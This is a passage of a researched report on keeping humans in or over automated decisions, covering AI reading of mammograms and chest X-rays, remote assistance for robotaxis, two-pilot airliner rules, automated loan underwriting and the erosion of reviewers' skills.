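In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would outperform them within five years. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

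Yet radiologists are scarce. Knowable Magazine says their number is growing steadily and gives a projection of at least 26% more over the next three decades. That is only about 0.8% a year, and nobody can foresee AI's effect that far ahead. Keen, in *Automation, not replacement*, reports that yearly turnover among American radiologists rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and that about 19% of European radiologists will retire within five years. Nevada has nine radiologists per 100,000 residents, according to FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026). Their time is expensive too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put it at $3.60 a minute, or $216 an hour. (The San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of about 600 imaging staff, which Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*,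 describes, is of the technologists who take the scans.)

### From two readers to one, or none

The best evidence on AI in radiology comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on the estimated risk, and helped them find suspicious areas.

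Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial only had to show that the AI group's rate wasn't more than 20% higher, and it did.

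These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With AI, only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings, so most of the extra 1.4 would probably not have been noticed in the following two years. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm.

Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If the entire cut came from dropping second readings, about 88% of the mammograms had a single reader. The trial is therefore evidence that AI can reduce the number of people per decision, but it can't show whether the last reader is necessary, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

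A Spanish trial went further by letting the AI class low-risk mammograms as normal by itself, while two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this excluded two thirds of mammograms from human reading and found 15% more cancers, but also called nearly 15% more women back for further tests. The trial included 31,301 women, according to France's Institut national du cancer. Each woman's mammogram also went through ordinary double reading, so nobody's diagnosis depended on the AI alone.

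One hospital has used AI in place of one of its two readers since mid-2023. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the hospital now calls back fewer women than it did before the pandemic, but other things may also have changed since then.

| Arrangement | Radiologists per mammogram | Compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial | One or two, depending on risk | 44% less reading, 29% more cancers found |
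| Hospital using AI as a reader | One | 2.5% of women called back, down from 2.8% |
| Spanish trial | None if low risk, otherwise two | 64% less reading, 15% more cancers found, nearly 15% more women called back |

### What radiologists do with the AI's opinion

In these trials, AI helped mostly by deciding how many people should read a mammogram. In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues instead showed radiologists the AI's assessment and found that this didn't improve diagnoses on average.

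They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone and others with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The assessments of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answers. The AI dated from 2019, three years after Hinton's forecast, and was more accurate than 78% of the participants on the two main findings, so his technical prediction was about right for this narrow task.

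When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer and took 4% longer. Their diagnoses got better when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and worse when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own even though both come largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of one to four. The AI's score is based on the same shadow and would triple the odds for somebody who hadn't seen the X-ray. It adds no new information for her, so she should stay at 20%. In the model that fits the data best, radiologists give the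 AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, which here multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.33. She moves to 25%, which is too high because she has counted the shadow twice. Underweighting alone could never make her estimate worse, since she would still move in the right direction.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, assuming that each human reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. No matter how much a missed diagnosis costs, people should take part in at most about half of the cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's result. This analysis considers one disease at a time, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong.

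Hospital records also show radiologists overruling AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and a smaller share later. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may just have become less willing to overrule it.

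### Demand, other tasks and different errors

Several common explanations, such as rising demand, show why radiologists still have jobs but not why they read scans that AI could read. Hospitals order more scans than radiologists can comfortably handle, which keeps radiologists busy but should also make hospitals more eager to let AI clear the easy ones. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that hospitals buy AI because of the radiologist shortage, to increase capacity and not to replace radiologists.

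AI adds little capacity while a person still reads every scan. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which alerts are false. AI that drafts the report does better. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a trial with nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which it cut the time per X-ray from about 189 seconds to 160, enough for a radiologist to read 18% more. If the number of scans grew by 5% a year, demand would absorb that gain in about three and a half years.

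Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. These tasks would keep some of them employed even if AI did all the reading, but they can't explain why so many radiologists still read scans, since interpreting images is most radiologists' main job.

A better reason to keep a human reader is that people and machines make different errors. Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. Replacing the radiologist would be a mistake if she finds some of the 5% that the AI misses. If she finds two-fifths of those, the pair reaches 97%, provided she also accepts every nodule the AI correctly finds.

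The experiment with chest X-rays suggests that this advantage is real but hard to use. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its opinion with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88. On average, the radiologists who saw the AI's opinion achieved none of that gain. The difference in errors is therefore a much stronger reason to have radiologists read some scans independently than to have them approve the AI's answers.

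AI also makes errors that no radiologist would. Carey describes a December 2025 debate at which Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist, cited AI reports that included an artificial hip on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier scans that didn't exist. Another speaker, Eun Kyoung Hong, had found unsupported statements in up to 20% of AI-written reports, though she expected a solution soon. These errors matter less for a system that only picks out normal X-rays, because it can leave anything unfamiliar for a person to read, while a system that writes full reports has to deal with whatever the image might contain.

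### Liability, permission and pay

Malpractice law affects how radiologists use AI, since mock jurors are harsher on a doctor who misses what the AI flagged. It's less clear that the law requires a doctor to read the scan. If nobody does, the patient can still sue the hospital or the AI's maker, and both have a reason to prefer that a radiologist stay responsible. Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to explain the radiologists' mistakes in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether it made them unwilling to rule out a disease, but participants lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy.

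Regulation is a more direct barrier. The FDA has mostly cleared tools that support a doctor's decision. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that two American radiology organisations asked the agency in 2020 not to create a route to approval for AI that works alone. They argued that algorithms often performed poorly on unfamiliar equipment and patients. This was a fair objection, but the organisations also represent the people such AI would replace. The profession still has influence. At the 2025 debate, the government-relations director of one of these organisations said that policymakers were waiting for radiologists to signal that particular problems had been solved.

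Approval for sale doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for a product. Imaging Technology News reports that, according to the market-data company MedScout, reimbursement determines which imaging AI comes into wide use. How radiologists are paid also matters. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg points out that breast radiologists are now paid mainly by volume of work. If AI read the quick, normal mammograms, radiologists would be left with the slow ones at the same fee, and would have good reason to object unless the fee rose.

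### Scans that no person reads

In a few narrow uses, AI already decides without a person. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. It has a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Keen gives ChestLink's precision as 99.9%, which would mean one in 1,000 of the X-rays it clears is abnormal.

The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* finds that autonomous systems could handle 42.3% of chest X-rays on average, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million. The systems recognised 97.8% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists recognised between 53.6% and 95.5%. If 300 of 1,000 patients had an abnormal X-ray, the AI would miss about seven and the best of those radiologists about 13. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different patients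 and diseases. Gefter, who argued against autonomous reading in the debate, accepted that AI does well at identifying normal X-rays and at screening for tuberculosis in places with few doctors.

In the United States, LumineticsCore examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. It was probably easier to accept because it looks for a single disease and a specialist examines every patient it refers.

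Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads every other mammogram. The certificate covers only organised screening. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that Vara's main study tested a different use of the AI. According to MedTech Dive, Vara paid for that study, which compared ordinary double reading with double reading supported by AI.

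Vara credits the certificate to a monitoring system that tracks each clinic's equipment and its rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that clinic go back to reading every mammogram. People are therefore over the loop for normal mammograms and also serve as the human fallback. If the AI had been clearing two thirds of mammograms, as in the Spanish trial, switching it off would triple the number radiologists had to read.

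### The New York proposal

On March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, which is close to what the Spanish trial tested. The head of a smaller Brooklyn hospital called the idea a game-changer.

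David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, said the network's AI is wrong only about three times in 10,000 when it clears a woman who isn't at high risk. That rate is low partly because most women are healthy. By the Swedish figures, clearing every woman without reading her scan would be wrong about 70 times in 10,000. In the same trial, 15 to 18 women in 10,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings even with human readers, so Lubarsky's figure may rest on shorter follow-up or healthier patients.

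Radiologists were furious, and Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients. The Doctors Council (2026), which represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, asked its leaders to "value healers over algorithms". Suhail's claim is too sweeping for mammograms, since the Spanish trial found more cancers with two thirds of them unread by radiologists, but it is more persuasive for scans that could show almost anything.

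Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said radiologists account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would save under $92 million a year, which wouldn't close the department's expected $1.2 billion deficit. That would still be a lot of money, though, and Katz proposed replacing only some of them. Brunner also doubted that the technology was ready and expected lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any change in the rules.

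In New York, lack of permission seems to be what stops hospitals from automating the reading of normal screening mammograms, since some hospital chiefs want to do it and trials support at least part of their plan. In Europe, a certificate has removed one legal barrier, but people still read the scans. Vara itself doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately, and says some screening guidelines may not yet allow it. For complicated scans, the AI's errors are still a bigger obstacle than the rules, so changing the rules would make less difference.

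Even without a rule requiring it, hospitals might still pay radiologists to read mammograms the AI had cleared. Suppose each reading costs $10 and the AI misses cancer in three of every 10,000 mammograms it clears. If a radiologist catches half of those cancers, each one costs about $67,000 to find. If she catches a tenth, because the remaining cancers are hard for anyone to see, each costs about $333,000. These figures leave out the harm done when radiologists are in short supply and time spent on mammograms that are almost certainly normal delays the diagnosis of patients whose scans are more likely to show disease.

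## How far have robotaxis, airliners and consumer lending removed people from single decisions?

Robotaxi companies have taken the driver out of the car, even though a car in traffic has to brake or steer at once. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, although autopilots have flown most of the average flight for decades. Consumer lenders make many loans without any employee looking at the application.

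### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

Companies usually start testing robotaxis with a safety driver in each car, who watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. At this stage they save nothing on wages. They save money when they replace the safety drivers with remote assistance, in which office staff help many cars over a data link.

Waymo, America's largest robotaxi company, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). The ratio may have changed since, because the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

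Some of those vehicles are always parked or charging, so distance is a better measure of how much work the agents do. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. That is one hour of an agent's time for every 340 miles, or every 34 rides.

The Chinese company Pony.ai increased the number of vehicles per remote assistant from 20 to 30 within about a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US): The profitability behind Robotaxi starting to make a profit*. Pony AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) confirms that the ratio improved but gives no figure. The table assumes that each worker costs the employer $30 an hour in total.

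| Arrangement | Vehicles per person | Labour cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1 | $30.00 |
| Pony.ai's earlier ratio | 20 | $1.50 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | $0.70 |

Replacing a safety driver with remote helpers at the first ratio of cars to helpers saves $28.50 an hour, and more than doubling the number of cars per helper saves only another 80 cents. If half of Waymo's cars were off the road at any time, remote help would cost $1.40 per hour of driving, still less than a twentieth of a driver's wage. A robotaxi company therefore gets nearly all of the saving while still employing remote helpers.

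The remaining cost is still substantial for a large fleet. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, 2026). At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty, costing over $120 million a year at $30 an hour. Waymo probably pays less than that on average, since about half of its agents work in the Philippines. It also says that agents now receive fewer requests for help per mile driven.

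Robotaxis need other workers besides remote agents. In *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, Salvador (2026) describes research finding that human work moves into other roles. But mechanics, cleaners and depot staff do work that automation leaves over, and they don't check the car's decisions.

### What remote staff may command

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff could do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its remote staff only to offer information and advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so, and it pulls over if nobody answers.

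Waymo's agents can answer questions sent by a car or propose a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject the path. Waymo's reply to Markey also describes a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Staff had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its staff more power, letting them take over a stopped or barely moving car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph. In July 2026 Tesla filed a report on a crash that counts as a remote-operator collision under regulators' categories, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

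Remote staff can't help much in an emergency. Waymo says they answer in a matter of seconds, but a car at 40 mph covers about 176 feet in three seconds, so avoiding a child who runs into the road depends entirely on the software. Remote staff mostly deal with cars that are stuck or whose software has low confidence about how to proceed.

Waymo's cars request help from agents, who don't watch the cars for trouble themselves. This is a form of selective review, and it has the usual weakness that an AI doesn't request help when it is confident but wrong. Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and having agents on duty hadn't prevented either problem.

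An agent can also give the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This car presumably needed advice because it couldn't judge the situation itself, so it evidently couldn't tell that the advice was dangerous.

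All seven companies refused to say how often their remote operators step in, so outsiders can't calculate a catch rate. No federal standard sets the number of operators or their training. Companies can also mostly choose where operators work, since only Florida requires them to be in the United States, as Markey's office noted in its letter to the companies.

### Taking the monitor out of the car

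Waymo's record is the best evidence that a robotaxi doesn't need a driver inside. Waymo reports that, over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company made the comparison itself, but the difference is large enough, over enough miles, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Tesla's results are harder to interpret. The company opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a human monitor in the front of each car, and reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated the rate at one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate, according to Grzelewski's *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026).

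At least the first eight of those crashes happened with monitors aboard, according to Common Dreams, so the crashes don't show what happens when the monitors leave. The monitors may also have prevented other crashes. On January 22, 2026, Tesla started giving rides without a monitor in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). A day later, Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that monitors were following in other vehicles, so Tesla was still paying their wages at that stage. The unmonitored fleet reached only eight cars before it appeared to shrink, according to a tracker's count in Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

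In September, Tesla put the Cybercab into service. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who saw a crash coming couldn't take over. The cars crashed eight times in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that the two that injured people happened during high-speed tests with a driver. Without the number of miles driven, nobody can say whether four slow crashes is a good or bad record.

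### Why airliners still have two pilots

A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the radio operator and navigator, and computers that monitored the engines and fuel replaced the engineer. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets. A new version of the Boeing 747 reduced its crew from three to two in 1989, and large airliners have had two pilots since.

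The three crew members who left the cockpit had jobs that equipment could take over. But part of the second pilot's job is to check the first pilot and replace him if he falls ill, and a better autopilot does neither. American and European rules also require two pilots on large airliners, however good the autopilot is.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. This is a smaller step than removing a pilot, because both would still be on board. The main saving would be on the longest flights, where airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns to rest.

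Suppose a pilot costs an airline $300 per flight-hour. Leaving out the third pilot on a 12-hour flight saves $3,600, or $14.40 for each of 250 passengers. If a crash costs $3.6 billion, mostly for the lives lost, the third pilot is worth her cost only if she prevents at least one crash per million such flights. Fewer than one airline flight in a million has a fatal accident today, so an airline that followed this break-even rule might drop the third pilot even if doing so doubled the fatal accident rate.

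EASA's criterion was whether flying with one pilot in the cruise would be at least as safe overall as flying with two. A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the study, which included experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The experiments measured pilots' workload, awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and when equipment failed.

The study concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot illness, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the risks that couldn't be offset. Flying with only one pilot on board would be a bigger step, since nobody else would be there to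 take over.

This doesn't prove that one pilot is more dangerous, because the manufacturers had to show that one pilot was equally safe, which is hard when accidents are this rare. By the same calculation as for driver assistance, they would need about three million flights without a fatal accident to show a rate below one per million flights. Simulators can reveal particular hazards but can't measure a rate that low.

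EASA has paused its work on rules for single-pilot operations. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits with systems that manage workload and monitor the pilot's health, AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports. The pilot and the machine would then be checking each other. The agency doesn't oppose AI in the cockpit and is moving towards specific requirements for it, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

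Pilots' unions want to keep both pilots at the controls. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association welcomed the study's result and objects to putting economic gains ahead of safety. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), in *Safety Starts With 2*, calls any reduction "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands two pilots at every stage of flight. Unions have an interest in pilots' jobs, but the regulator's study supports them on this point.

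The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports that 76% of about 7,200 pilots surveyed for the European Cockpit Association had briefly and involuntarily fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but the result is still an argument against having only one pilot awake by design. If each pilot dozed 1% of the time, independently of the other, a lone pilot would leave the controls unattended for 1% of the cruise and a pair for 0.01%. The real difference is smaller because two people on the same night flight get tired together. The survey also suggests that having two people in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that both are alert.

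### Loans that nobody reads

Lenders were scoring applicants by formula decades before today's AI. The American company Upstart, which arranges personal and car loans for banks and investors, reported that about 90% of its loans in 2024 needed no human involvement on its side. That figure leaves out applicants whom the software refused and those who gave up when someone asked for more documents. For small purchases, services such as Klarna decide in seconds at the checkout, where waiting for a person would be impractical.

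The applications that still reach an employee tend to be from people whose identity or income software can't confirm, or for large and complicated loans. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures many American mortgages, has a scoring system that either accepts an application or marks it "refer". A human underwriter must assess every referred application before the agency will insure the loan. Accepted applications need less human judgment, but the lender is still responsible for the accuracy of the data behind the score.

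An underwriter who rejects loans the software approved must prevent enough defaults to make up for the profit lost on borrowers who would have repaid. Suppose a $10,000 loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $6,000 if the borrower defaults. Rejecting the loan makes sense only if the chance of default is above one in seven. Reviewing 100 approved loans would also cost $2,500 if the underwriter spent half an hour on each at $50 an hour.

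| She refuses ten of the 100 | Losses avoided | Profit given up | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two would have defaulted | $12,000 | $8,000 | $2,500 | +$1,500 |
| One would have defaulted | $6,000 | $9,000 | $2,500 | −$5,500 |

The lender can't easily tell which row it is in, because it never learns whether the applicants its reviewer refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random few of them anyway, which would work like a planted test case but lead to some extra defaults. The lender does see the outcome when the reviewer approves someone the software rejected.

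Evidence on human judgment in lending is mixed. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analysed a randomised experiment at an American car lender. Loans underwritten by an algorithm were about 10% more profitable than those underwritten by people, and they defaulted less often. This comparison supports replacing underwriters, but it doesn't test whether an underwriter can improve on the algorithm's decisions.

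In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) gave some lenders a slider to adjust an AI model's recommendation. Those lenders made better decisions on average than lenders who couldn't adjust it. But they were extending credit to businesses, and could know things about a customer that the model didn't. As with radiologists and fact-checkers, an underwriter has less to add if she sees only the information the software has already used.

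American law requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons they were refused, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR gives some applicants the right to ask for a person to be involved.

### Why the three industries differ

The table sets the industries side by side, using the wages assumed above.

| | Robotaxi | Long-haul airliner | Consumer loan |
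|---|---|---|---|
| People | One agent per 43 vehicles at Waymo | At least two pilots per flight | None for about nine in ten Upstart loans |
| What they may do | Advise the car, or in Tesla's case drive it slowly | Take full control | Approve, refuse or ask for documents |
| Labour cost | $0.70 per vehicle-hour | $600 per flight-hour for two | $25 per application reviewed |
| Main reason they remain | Cars get stuck or unsure | Safety rules and the need for a backup | Unconfirmed data and mortgage rules |

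The size of the possible loss explains only part of the difference. A default might cost a lender a few thousand dollars, while a plane crash can kill hundreds of people. But robotaxis have no driver, even though they can kill people too.

Whether a system can safely stop and wait for a person matters at least as much. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can usually pull over and wait for a remote agent, and a loan application can wait for days. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so somebody on board has to be able to take over. A pilot also has more time to help than a remote agent does. If both engines fail at cruising height, the crew may have 20 minutes to restart them or find somewhere to land. A car may have less than a second to avoid a pedestrian, so a remote agent can't help and a person inside would have to pay constant attention.

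Lenders also benefit from pooling their mistakes. If 8% of borrowers default, a lender with 10,000 loans expects 800 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the total will rarely differ from 800 by more than about 55, so the lender can set interest rates that cover the losses. It can also reconsider someone it wrongly refused. Insurance can spread the financial cost of a crash, but it can't undo the deaths. Pooling doesn't protect a lender whose model misjudges thousands of borrowers in the same way. Such a flaw is like the software fault that led Waymo to recall its whole fleet. A person who reviews overall results is more useful against this kind of error than one who checks single applications.

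Aviation and road-safety regulators also place the burden of proof differently. European airlines can't fly with one pilot at the controls for long stretches until someone shows that it is as safe as two, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab on September 3, 2026, and the federal road-safety agency opened an inquiry into the basis for Tesla's certification of the vehicle the same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

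The second approach exposes the public to more risk at first, but it produces evidence. Waymo could collect 127 million driverless miles because regulators let its cars drive them. That is still a short distance for measuring deaths, since American drivers would have only about one or two fatal crashes in as many miles. Airlines face a harder problem, because their accidents are rarer still and the two-pilot rule prevents the single-pilot flights that might show whether a second pilot is needed.

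## Do firms keep enough skilled people to oversee AI?

A person has to know how to do the work to check an AI's output or take over from it. Most of today's reviewers learned by doing the work for years, and many started with the routine cases that firms now automate first. A firm can therefore keep its reviewers and still gradually lose the skill they need.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode the skills needed to oversee it. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave human operators to do the rest and monitor the machine. Operators must then handle the hardest moments, such as sudden failures, without the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation means operators need more training. Bonuses can get bored reviewers to look harder, but they don't help reviewers who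 no longer recognise mistakes.

### Giving up output to keep people in practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat practice as an investment. In their model, an AI does better than the worker when it functions, but in a share π (pi) of cases it fails and she has to do the task alone. The firm chooses her engagement, *h*, from 0 (the AI works alone) to 1 (she takes full part). If the AI gets a share *A* of cases right and she gets a share *s* right by herself, the share right when the AI functions is

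*A* − δ × *h* × (*A* − *s*),

where δ (delta) is the weight of her input. Involving her costs output, because *s* is lower than *A*. But it also affects her skill, which changes over the period by

(1 − π) × (*h* × (φ × π + γ) − γ) × (*A* − *s*).

Here γ (gamma) is how fast she loses skill when the AI does the work, and φ (phi) is how fast she learns when she takes part.

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 cases a year for two years. The AI fails in 20% of cases and gets 90% of the rest right, while the worker gets 70% right. Let δ be 0.1, γ 0.5 and φ 1.25. If the AI works alone whenever it can, it gets 7,200 of its 8,000 cases right, and the worker gets 1,400 of the other 2,000 right. If she takes full part, accuracy on the 8,000 drops to 88%, so the firm gets 160 fewer right. In the second year, the firm has no later years to invest for, so it lets the AI work alone whenever it can.

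| | AI works alone in year 1 | Worker takes full part in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cases in year 1 | 8,600 | 8,440 |
| Her own accuracy in year 2 | 62% | 74% |
| Correct cases in year 2 if the AI fails in 20% | 8,440 | 8,680 |
| Correct cases in year 2 if the AI fails in 10% | 8,720 | 8,840 |

If the AI still fails in 20% of cases in year 2, her practice gains the firm 240 correct cases, more than the 160 it gave up. If the AI fails in only 10%, the gain is 120, which is less than the firm gave up. The firm breaks even at a failure rate of about 13%.

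The firm also has to pay a more skilled worker more. If each correct case is worth $10, the net gain of 80 cases is $800, and a raise above that would outweigh it. Singh and colleagues assume that pay rises ever more steeply with skill. A firm whose workers can't leave therefore aims for just enough skill for takeovers. It engages its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and their raises cost least.

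Workers also get practice when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI makes their skill harder to maintain. To keep her accuracy at 70%, the worker in the example has to take part in 67% of the work if the AI fails in 20% of cases, 80% if it fails in 10%, and 98% if it fails in 1%. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm therefore has to give up more to keep her skilled, even though it expects to need her less.

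In this model everyone can see when the AI has failed, so the worker takes over after a failure but doesn't review the AI's work. If she could also catch errors that the AI didn't flag, engaging her might raise output immediately. The model may undervalue skill in work such as medicine or software, where an AI can be wrong without anyone noticing.

### When workers can leave

Workers take their skills with them when they change jobs. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm won't pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Similarly, Singh and colleagues find that when workers give little thought to what a job will teach them, two competing firms engage their workers no more, and usually less, than a firm whose workers can't leave.

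If workers care a lot about learning, firms can attract them by offering practice. This matters most if salary bands stop firms from competing on pay. Firms then give practice mainly to the more skilled of the workers whom the AI outperforms. Involving these workers reduces output less, since they are nearly as good as the AI, and additional skill adds more to their future pay. The least skilled workers may get no practice at all, although a firm without competitors would have involved them most.

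Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one of the paper's examples, one firm trains its workers and the other doesn't, then both compete for the same people. The firm that doesn't train earns 7.732 per worker, while the one that does earns 7.465. This shows that free-riding can be more profitable, but not that it is with today's AI, because the AI in the example fails in 72% of cases at first and 48% later.

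Engagement may be highest when the AI is only moderately reliable. If the AI never fails, an engaged worker gets no practice at working alone. If it fails occasionally, she gets that practice and learns more for each unit of output the firm gives up, so more people want the job. If it fails often, each worker earns the firm less, so the firm has less reason to attract workers. In one example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time.

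The peak appears only when workers can leave, and it weakens or disappears if people learn only from working with the AI or only from its failures. Few firms would use an AI that fails half the time, so if the example is representative, most firms are already past the peak, where better reliability means less practice. A more capable AI has the opposite effect on workers who can leave, because it gives them more to learn.

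### Missing juniors and recorded experts

Junior staff have usually done enough routine work to cover the cost of employing them while they learn. Suppose a junior accountant costs $80,000 a year and does $80,000 worth of work during her training. If an AI can do the same work for $10,000, employing her costs the firm an extra $70,000 a year. Three years of training then cost $210,000, or $420,000 per expert if half of the juniors leave.

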